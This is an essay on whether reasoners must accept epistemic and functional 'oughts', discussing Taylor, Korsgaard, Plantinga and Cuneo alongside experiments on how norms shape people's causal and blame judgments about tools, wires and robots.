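Many set-points have little to do with anyone's beliefs about what ought to happen. During a fever, the body's set-point for temperature rises and the patient shivers until she is hotter, but she doesn't conclude that she ought to be at 39 degrees. Taylor can exclude this example because her premise covers only things the agent controls. It is harder to exclude a smoker who keeps her nicotine level steady by lighting a cigarette whenever it drops. She controls whether she smokes, and she thinks she ought not to.

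Taylor could say that the smoker has two conflicting set-points and so accepts two conflicting "oughts". That describes trying to give up smoking fairly well. But then "she believes that she ought to smoke" means little more than that something moves her to smoke.

*Teleology and Normativity* (Silverstein 2016) raises a similar problem for J. David Velleman's theory of action. On Velleman's theory, behaviour counts as action if a drive to understand what one is doing regulates it, and an action is correct if it achieves this understanding. Silverstein objects that having such a drive is only a fact about what moves people, and that Velleman hasn't explained how it gives anyone a reason. Similarly, a set-point may explain why the mathematician goes back when she notices a slip, but not why she should care about slips.

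Taylor has one advantage over Velleman. Her set-points are meant to explain what it is to *believe* that one ought to do something, so her explanation doesn't have to make the belief true.

Another complaint was that Taylor's conclusion is too obvious to be interesting. One reader suggested that her argument amounts to saying that some practices are so important for accuracy that anyone with accurate beliefs probably follows them. The reader didn't see why this was any more interesting than saying that people with accurate beliefs probably have glasses. Taylor answered that the summary was close to what she meant, and that it was clearly true of checking proofs. She didn't mention the glasses, but they differ from these practices because the mathematician can learn that she has no glasses and still believe that the proof is valid. She loses her reason for believing it if she learns that she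 wasn't trying to interpret the symbols correctly.

### How many agents are reflective enough

The reader who doubted the axioms also thought that Taylor's restriction to reflective agents greatly weakens her claim, because even people often don't reflect on their beliefs. Coherence is useful and reflection is difficult, so evolution should mostly produce agents that are coherent but unreflective. Taylor replied that it is hard to say anything general about incoherent agents, who might even believe that "eels are not eels". But as the reader pointed out, an unreflective agent isn't necessarily incoherent, because it can have no opinion about the source of its beliefs without contradicting itself.

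Another reader worried about the definition of "reflective". Someone could build a competent system that doesn't keep track of whether its beliefs are consistent, and Taylor would presumably say that it isn't reflective enough. If she says this about every counterexample, "reflective" will come to mean "accepts these oughts", and her thesis will be true by definition. This reader also offered to match any list of "oughts" with a list of ways people violate them.

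The violations aren't a serious problem, because people can accept an "ought" and still break it, as employees sometimes do when they are late for work. The worry about the definition is more serious. Taylor can meet it by defining a reflective agent only as someone who can ask whether her own beliefs are justified, but such an agent may not have asked this about the plate. On this definition, the argument covers the beliefs that someone has questioned and that depend on her own deliberate work.

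### When other people did the checking

Mathematicians take most of the theorems they use from books and journals. One might therefore say that authors and referees ought to follow the norms of mathematics, but that this requires nothing of their readers. Taylor answers this reply with an argument about fraud. Suppose a professor is thinking of publishing false theorems. If other mathematicians think as he does, his decision to cheat is evidence that they cheated too, including the earlier ones whose results he relies on.

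In the comments, she gives a simpler version of the argument. A hundred bureaucrats keep a company's accounts one after another, and none of them knows her place in the sequence. Each would quite like to falsify the records, but wants even more to know how much money the company has. If they all decide in the same way, a bureaucrat who falsifies the records has inherited false ones too, unless she was first. If every position is equally likely, the chance that she was first is only 1 in 100, so she does better to keep honest records.

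A reader found it contrived to assume that the bureaucrats don't know their position. He also argued that if hardly anyone in the past reasoned this way, the professor learns very little about them from his own decision. Other people can also check proofs fairly easily, and false theorems eventually lead to contradictions. If mathematicians were honest mainly for Taylor's reason, we would expect more fraud in mathematics than in other fields, but there seems to be less. These are good objections to the argument about fraud, but they don't affect the argument about using oneself as a tool, since even someone who takes a theorem from a journal has to read it correctly.

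### Accept the "ought" or drop the belief

If the argument works, the mathematician can't reasonably rely on her own checking while denying that she ought to check properly. She can avoid doing both by accepting the "ought" or by giving up the belief.

Suppose she read the last ten pages of the proof while watching football. She could reread them, or she could admit that she hasn't really checked the proof and go to bed. Nothing in Taylor's argument counts against going to bed. If she had promised an editor a report by the morning, she would have a reason to reread the pages, but that reason would come from the promise.

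Taylor doesn't claim otherwise. She says people can "sacrifice epistemology" by choosing to lie and to confuse themselves. Before a reader brought up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, she had explained that she wasn't claiming the "oughts" reasoners must accept are true. On her view, the physicists on the project had to accept that they ought to do their calculations properly. It doesn't follow that they ought to have built a bomb, or even done the calculations.

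Giving up all one's beliefs is much harder than giving up one. Taylor observes that she can't doubt her mind without using it, so anyone who reasons at all probably has to accept some "oughts" about reasoning. But this shows only that she can't easily avoid accepting them, not that she has a duty to reason.

Even if Hilary Kornblith is right that we all ought to desire the truth, that general desire wouldn't require the mathematician to have an opinion about this particular proof, so it wouldn't supply the duty. Kornblith's reason, as *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* describes it, is that the truth helps us to satisfy whatever other desires we have. The norms of belief would then be instrumental "oughts" with an end that everyone ought to share. The paper agrees with Kornblith that these norms are part of the natural world, but denies that they come from a desire.

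### Korsgaard, Plantinga and Cuneo

Christine Korsgaard hopes to reach a stronger conclusion than Taylor's, which applies only to people who want to keep their belief. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she observes that a house should have a roof because it should provide shelter, but if someone asks why it should provide shelter, we can only say that this is what a house is. She thinks action has a standard built into it in the same way, because its function is to make the agent into a unified self. Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, explains that Kantians want an argument of this kind because if morality followed from the conditions for acting at all, it would apply to every agent, whatever she cared about.

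Silverstein argues that Korsgaard's view leaves no room for thoroughly bad actions. If unifying the agent makes behaviour both an action and a good one, behaviour that completely fails to unify the agent isn't an action. Korsgaard replies that something can be an action to a greater or lesser degree. But then, Silverstein says, the worse an action is, the less the standard applies to it. Taylor's standard avoids this problem because it applies to the mathematician when she relies on her checking, however badly she did it.

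Another of Silverstein's objections does apply to Taylor's argument. A knife made of cotton is a bad knife, but that alone doesn't give even a professional knife maker a reason to use steel. She has a reason if she needs something that cuts. Likewise, a careless check is a bad check, but the mathematician has a reason to be careful only if she wants to know whether the proof is valid, or if someone else is depending on her.

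Smith is more optimistic than Taylor about getting an "ought" from a function. Hearts are for pumping blood, so we can rank them by how well they do it, and say on that basis what a heart is supposed to do. He wants to do the same for agents, which he defines as anything that can know its world and satisfy its desires in it. If he succeeds, he will have derived an "ought" from an "is", which Taylor doesn't attempt.

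Alvin Plantinga's theory of knowledge links belief and function without requiring the believer to reflect on her faculties. He calls whatever turns a true belief into knowledge "warrant". A belief has warrant only if the faculties that produced it were working properly, as they ought to work. Among other conditions, the faculties must also be in a suitable environment and have the purpose of producing true beliefs. Someone who sees a plate can meet all these conditions without having any opinion about her eyes.

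If Plantinga is right, every piece of knowledge depends on a functional "ought", a claim that fits the title of Taylor's essay better than her own argument does. But this "ought" applies to the person's faculties, like the one about the mathematician's liver, and she doesn't have to accept it.

Taylor noticed only after writing the essay that her argument resembles one by Terence Cuneo. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Cuneo argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, which are facts about what people ought to believe or have reason to believe. The usual objections to moral facts, such as the objection that these facts would bind people regardless of what those people want, apply to epistemic facts too. But there are epistemic facts, he says, so there are moral facts.

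Both arguments start from norms we rely on when we reason, but Cuneo concludes that there are moral facts, while Taylor concludes only that reasoners accept some "oughts". Most of these "oughts" don't seem to be moral. One reader compared them to the rules of a game. Taylor agreed that some norms aren't ethical, but said that knowledge depends on at least some that are. The norm against publishing false theorems is a plausible example of an ethical one.

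A critic can resist Cuneo's argument by denying that there are epistemic facts. Hazlett, in *Expressivism and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse*, discusses two ways to explain claims about what we ought to believe without assuming such facts. Expressivists think that someone who says we ought to follow the evidence is expressing an attitude, not describing a fact. Hazlett prefers convention-relativism, which, roughly, takes such claims to be about what our conventions require. Either view would undermine Cuneo's argument, but both are compatible with Taylor's. An expressivist can agree that the mathematician must accept that she ought to check carefully, and add that to accept this is to have the right attitude to careless checking.

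## Experiments on broken tools and people who break rules

Taylor's claim that someone who uses a fork applies an "ought" to it is partly about how people think. Philosophers usually support such claims by considering what one would naturally say about a dry pen or a flat battery. Psychologists can ask thousands of people who have never read any philosophy what they would say.

Most experimenters have studied norms by asking people what caused something to happen, because a direct question about what ought to happen is ambiguous. A participant who says that a fork ought to hold food might only mean that it probably will. Almost any outcome depends on several factors. A forest fire needs oxygen and dry wood as well as lightning, yet people say that the lightning caused it. If people tend to pick whichever factor broke a norm, they must be applying the norm, even though the question didn't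 mention it.

### A professor and a wire

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses the best-known example, a story that Knobe and Fraser tested. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take them too. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to take down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem."

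*The good, the bad, and the timely* points out that what Professor Smith did was as typical as what the assistant did and made the problem just as likely, so the difference can't come from how common each action was.

Hitchcock and Knobe think people single out the professor because of the alternatives they imagine. When something abnormal happens, we readily imagine something more normal in its place, but we seldom do the reverse. A student who has failed a test may think she would have passed if she had drunk less the night before. She is unlikely to think she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, though that may also be true. Similarly, participants imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, see that this would have prevented the problem, and call him the cause.

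A simpler explanation is that people blame the professor and express this by saying he caused the problem. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote a story with no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay elsewhere in the machine. One day both wires touch the battery, and the machine short-circuits.

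The study's 3,422 participants gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 to the statement that the red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit, and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is roughly one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy also favoured the red wire, though both their averages were higher, at 5.3 and 3.5.

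The same participants read about a hospital where a patient could get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both signed for it. The doctor signed against hospital policy, and the patient recovered. Although no one was to blame for the recovery, participants agreed more that the doctor's decision caused it (3.9) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5).

Knobe had also tested a story about employees. Lauren is supposed to oil the machines in a factory, and Jane isn't. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Either woman could have prevented this by oiling the machine. On a scale from 0 to 6, 35 people gave the statement that Lauren caused the breakdown an average rating of 3.34, while another 35 gave the same statement about Jane an average of 0.37.

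Hitchcock and Knobe think rules like Lauren's can work much as norms of proper functioning do in a machine. They imagine a company with rich, corrupt owners that makes dolls most families can't afford. It might not be morally wrong for an employee to break the company's rules about efficient production, but those rules would still define each employee's job. This is close to Taylor's comparison between tools and employees. The experiment doesn't separate norms of this kind from moral norms, though, because participants may have thought Lauren was careless as well as that she hadn't done her job.

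### Does "caused" mean "is responsible for"?

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann thought the question of who caused a problem might be ambiguous. Someone who asks it may want to know whose actions contributed to the problem or who is responsible for it. Their paper *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* compared this explanation with others, including Hitchcock and Knobe's.

In one of their stories, a man called Tom has two gardeners, Alex and Benni. Each gardener looks after a third of the plants alone, and they share the rest. Tom has read that using more than one fertiliser could damage the plants, so he wants both gardeners to use fertiliser A. Alex does, but Benni uses fertiliser B, and the plants they share dry up. In different versions, Benni decides to use B, picks it up by accident, never hears the instruction, or uses it because Alex has lied to him.

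Samland and Waldmann found that Benni's breaking the instruction affected whether people called him a cause, but not whether they called his fertiliser a cause. What Benni knew also made a difference. Samland and Waldmann concluded that people take the question about Benni to be about responsibility, and the question about the fertiliser to be about its physical contribution. If so, we might learn a lot from these experiments about how people judge each other but very little about how they judge tools.

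In *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, Phillips and Kominsky (2017) repeated the experiment with 610 people and analysed the answers of the 439 who had understood the story. They found the same pattern, in which the effect of Benni's conduct depended on whether the question was about the gardeners, their actions or the chemicals (p = .003).

But they had first asked participants whether it was relevant to consider what could have been different. The answers followed the same pattern and correlated with the causal judgments at 0.65 for the gardeners and 0.28 for the chemicals. People seem to imagine Benni choosing differently without imagining the fertiliser behaving differently, which is reasonable because nothing was wrong with the fertiliser. The original experiment shows that people don't extend a person's fault to the thing he uses, but not how they judge a thing that is itself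 faulty.

### A lever that often goes wrong

Phillips and Kominsky's second experiment was about a faulty thing. A university department has a vending machine with three levers. Professor Smith pulls the red one and an administrative assistant pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. There were three versions of the story:

- In the first, both levers give pencils, as they should, and anyone may take one.
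- In the second, the levers work, but professors aren't allowed to take pencils, and Smith knows this.
- In the third, Smith may take pencils but wants an eraser. The red lever is supposed to give erasers, but it often malfunctions and produces a broken pencil as well. Smith is new and doesn't know about the fault.

Each participant answered a question about either the two people or the two levers, and could name one or both as the cause. Of the 403 participants, 258 answered all the comprehension questions correctly. They tended to single out Smith but not the red lever when Smith broke the rule, and the lever but not Smith when the lever malfunctioned. When Smith followed the rule and the lever worked, there was no significant difference between the two questions (p = .288).

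The test statistic was 15.33 for the broken-rule contrast and 12.36 for the malfunction contrast (both p < .001). These figures are good evidence that the differences are real, but they don't directly measure how big the differences are. Another drawback is that more than a third of the participants failed the comprehension questions, though the main results held under less strict criteria.

This experiment is probably the closest of these to the cracked fork case. The red lever often malfunctions, and the researchers checked that participants didn't find the malfunction improbable, so participants weren't just reacting to a surprise. Similarly, the diner correctly predicts that her fork will snap and still thinks it ought to hold. The researchers also checked that participants saw nothing morally wrong in Smith's pulling the faulty lever.

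In a third experiment, 601 people read the version in which nothing goes wrong with the levers or the rules. Some had to describe a way Smith might not have taken a pencil, and others a way the lever might not have produced one. They then rated Smith and the lever as causes from 0 to 100. Among the 423 people included in the analysis, thinking about what else Smith could have done raised his rating from 18 to 33, and thinking about the lever raised its rating from 9 to 20. These are moderate effects of 0.48 and 0.42 standard deviations. They support Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation, although participants still mostly disagreed that either Smith or the lever had caused the problem.

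Kominsky and Phillips (2019) developed this work in four experiments, reported in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*. They again found that a malfunction affects causal judgments about an artefact much as immoral behaviour affects those about a person.

### When both parts are in the wrong place

If people treat a tool's function as a norm, functional norms should affect their judgments in the same detailed ways as moral norms do. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction with a mathematical model from earlier research.

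According to the model, people judge whether something is a cause by imagining a few alternative situations. If they imagine a situation without it, they check whether the outcome disappears. If they imagine a situation with it, they check whether the outcome still happens. Suppose that the outcome needs two factors, F and A. Without F, the outcome always disappears, but with F, it happens only if A is there too. So F should seem to be a cause to this degree:

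P(F absent) + P(F present) × P(A present)

These are the probabilities of *imagining* each possibility, and the model assumes that people more often imagine what ought to happen.

Suppose that F is the red wire touching the battery and A is the black wire touching it, and that people imagine a wire touching the battery eight times in ten if it is supposed to and twice in ten if it isn't. If both wires are supposed to touch the battery, the red wire scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.84. If only the black wire is supposed to, the red wire scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so breaking the norm adds 0.12 to its score. If the black wire isn't supposed to touch the battery, the red wire scores 0.36 if it is supposed to and 0.84 if it isn't, a difference of 0.48. Breaking a norm should therefore make more difference when the other factor breaks one too.

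Gill and colleagues tested the prediction for moral norms with 1,000 people. In one story, two people take the last copies of a new library book, and one or both may be stealing. They tested it for norms of proper functioning with 3,000 people and two stories, one about wires and a battery and the other about an alien with organs called a "puzzer" and a "denizer". The table shows how much higher people rated something as a cause, on a 7-point scale, when it broke a norm.

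| | The other factor conforms | The other factor breaks a norm too |
|---|---|---|
| People and moral norms | 2.30 | 2.75 |
| Wires and organs | 0.98 | 1.55 |

The prediction was right for both kinds of norm, and the evidence was stronger for the wires and organs (p < .001) than for the people (p = .019). The effect of a moral norm was about twice as large as that of a functional norm, but this doesn't show that people care half as much about functions, because the stories and questions also differed. For the moral norm, participants judged whether Sam "caused" the library to run out of copies, while for the functional norm they judged whether a buzzing sound happened "because" a wire touched the battery.

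### A bare "supposed to"

In the stories about wires, the experimenters tell participants which wire is supposed to touch the battery, so participants don't have to work out the norm from what the wires are for. The results therefore show how people use a norm they are given, but not where they think it comes from.

A norm can have this effect even if it has no obvious connection to a function. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) showed 275 people short videos in which two balls collide and one of them heads for a goal, sometimes past a movable paddle. Before each video, they told participants either that the balls weren't supposed to collide or that the paddle wasn't supposed to do what it was about to do. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what *would* cause it to get there.

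Participants more often chose whatever was breaking the norm. Breaking the norm multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 2.7 to 14, depending on the video. A wish to blame someone can't easily explain this, since there was nobody to blame and the outcome hadn't happened yet. In a later experiment, the effect didn't depend on whether the moving objects seemed to be agents.

But the collision wasn't a malfunction in any ordinary sense. The experimenters simply stipulated the norm, without explaining what the balls were for. Other researchers have found that even silly norms affect causal judgments, and they argue that the whole effect is a bias that comes from blame. The faulty lever is better evidence about functions, because participants learn what it is supposed to produce and that it produces something else.

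In *Crossed Wires*, Sytsma tested Hitchcock and Knobe's assumption that nobody could literally blame the red wire in their machine story. Across six studies of the story, participants tended to call the wire responsible and to blame it. His evidence suggests that they used these words in a normative but not distinctively moral sense, much as a mechanic might blame a gasket.

This weakens one argument against Samland and Waldmann. If people can call a wire responsible, they might also mean that it was responsible when they say it caused a short circuit. The dispute matters little for our purposes, because on either explanation people hold the wire to a norm, and apparently not a moral one.

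### What forks are for

Other psychologists have asked people directly about norms for kinds. Sandeep Prasada distinguishes two ways a property can belong to a kind. People accept both that dogs have four legs and that barns are red, despite the exceptions. But they agree that dogs, simply because they are dogs, *should* have four legs, and they don't think that barns should be red. Prasada calls the first connection "principled" and the second "statistical". Even four-year-olds make the distinction. They expect things to have properties with a principled connection to their kind, and they find "because it is a dog" a natural explanation of why something barks.

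Korman and Khemlani, in *These boots are made for walking*, apply the same theory to functions. "Forks are for eating" sounds right, but "forks are for washing" doesn't, although people wash forks about as often as they eat with them. Frequency therefore can't explain the difference, which supports the view that people don't treat a functional "ought" as merely a prediction.

"Should" in these sentences doesn't always refer to a function, since having four legs isn't what a dog is *for*. This fits Thomson's view that what a thing ought to be like depends on its kind, and that function is only one source of the standard. The sentences are also about dogs and forks in general, so someone could accept that forks are for eating and still have no opinion about the fork with the cracked handle. The vending machine experiment partly addresses this limitation, because participants were asked about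 one particular lever.

*Purposes in Law and in Life* (De Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2022) examined how people decide what a physical object or a rule is for. It compared the makers' original intention, current use, and the purpose that would be morally best. Across four studies, people seemed to use the same criteria for objects as for rules, and current use counted for more than original intention or moral value.

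If this is right, most people disagree with philosophers who give priority to the maker. Suppose a manufacturer designed a small fork for oysters, but everyone in the canteen has used it for cake for twenty years. The findings suggest that people would tend to say it is now for cake. They would presumably also be more willing to say it ought to work on a slice of cake, although the experimenters didn't ask about that. The findings also fit the idea that the camper's stone could acquire a proper function after being used for a few summers to drive in tent pegs.

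Original intention may still matter when a rule is too new to have an established use. Some participants considered rules like this, and the lawmakers' intentions seemed to affect their judgments. One possibility mentioned in the paper is that participants treated those intentions as a clue to how people would soon use the rule.

Moral value plays a minor role, so people can apparently say what something like a thumbscrew is for without thinking that its purpose is good.

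### Blaming a robot

A robot can malfunction like the lever, but people, including Professor Smith, also describe robots as making choices. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people. Participants read about a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several others. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more for not making it.

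*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants, about harm that a human and an autonomous machine had both contributed to. Participants mainly blamed whichever of the two had broken a norm.

We can't tell from these results which kind of norm people had in mind. Someone who blames a robot may think it acted wrongly, or may blame it the way Sytsma's participants blamed the wire. They may also be thinking of its programmers, whom people may judge by different norms.

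Some evidence suggests that people judge AI systems more like products. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, by Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, analysed Twitter posts about incidents involving AI. People often held the AI accountable for bad outcomes but judged humans by their intentions. The wording of a story also strongly affects these judgments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that the pattern of praise and blame changed when the researchers removed descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility. Participants then gave both robots and humans more credit for good consequences than blame for bad ones.

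Samland and Waldmann's garden experiment would be a good way to test whether people see a robot as something that acts on what it knows. Experimenters could put a robot in Benni's place and have Alex lie to it about the fertiliser. If people excuse the robot because of the lie, as they would excuse Benni, they probably do see it that way. If they blame it just as much as they would without the lie, they are probably treating it more like the lever.

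### Whether people are right to do this

Together, the experiments are good evidence that people apply norms to objects and distinguish these norms from moral ones. Showing that people are right to do so is harder. The philosophers in Hitchcock and Knobe's study judged the wires much as everyone else did, so the judgment isn't just a beginner's mistake. But philosophers could share a bias with everyone else, and testing more people wouldn't rule that out.

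Hitchcock and Knobe defend the practice as useful. Moving either wire away from the battery would prevent the short circuit. But the black wire may not be able to carry the same current as the red one, so leaving the red wire where it is could cause new problems. Several electricians working on different parts of the machine would also have to agree on which wire to move. They avoid both problems if they put the machine back as its designers intended. By calling the red wire the cause, people direct attention to the part it usually makes sense to fix.

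This is a good defence of paying attention to functional norms when we want a machine to work, but it applies equally well to a torture device, such as a thumbscrew with a stripped thread. Someone who says the thread caused the failure has correctly identified the part to replace, but she may have excellent reasons not to want the thumbscrew repaired.
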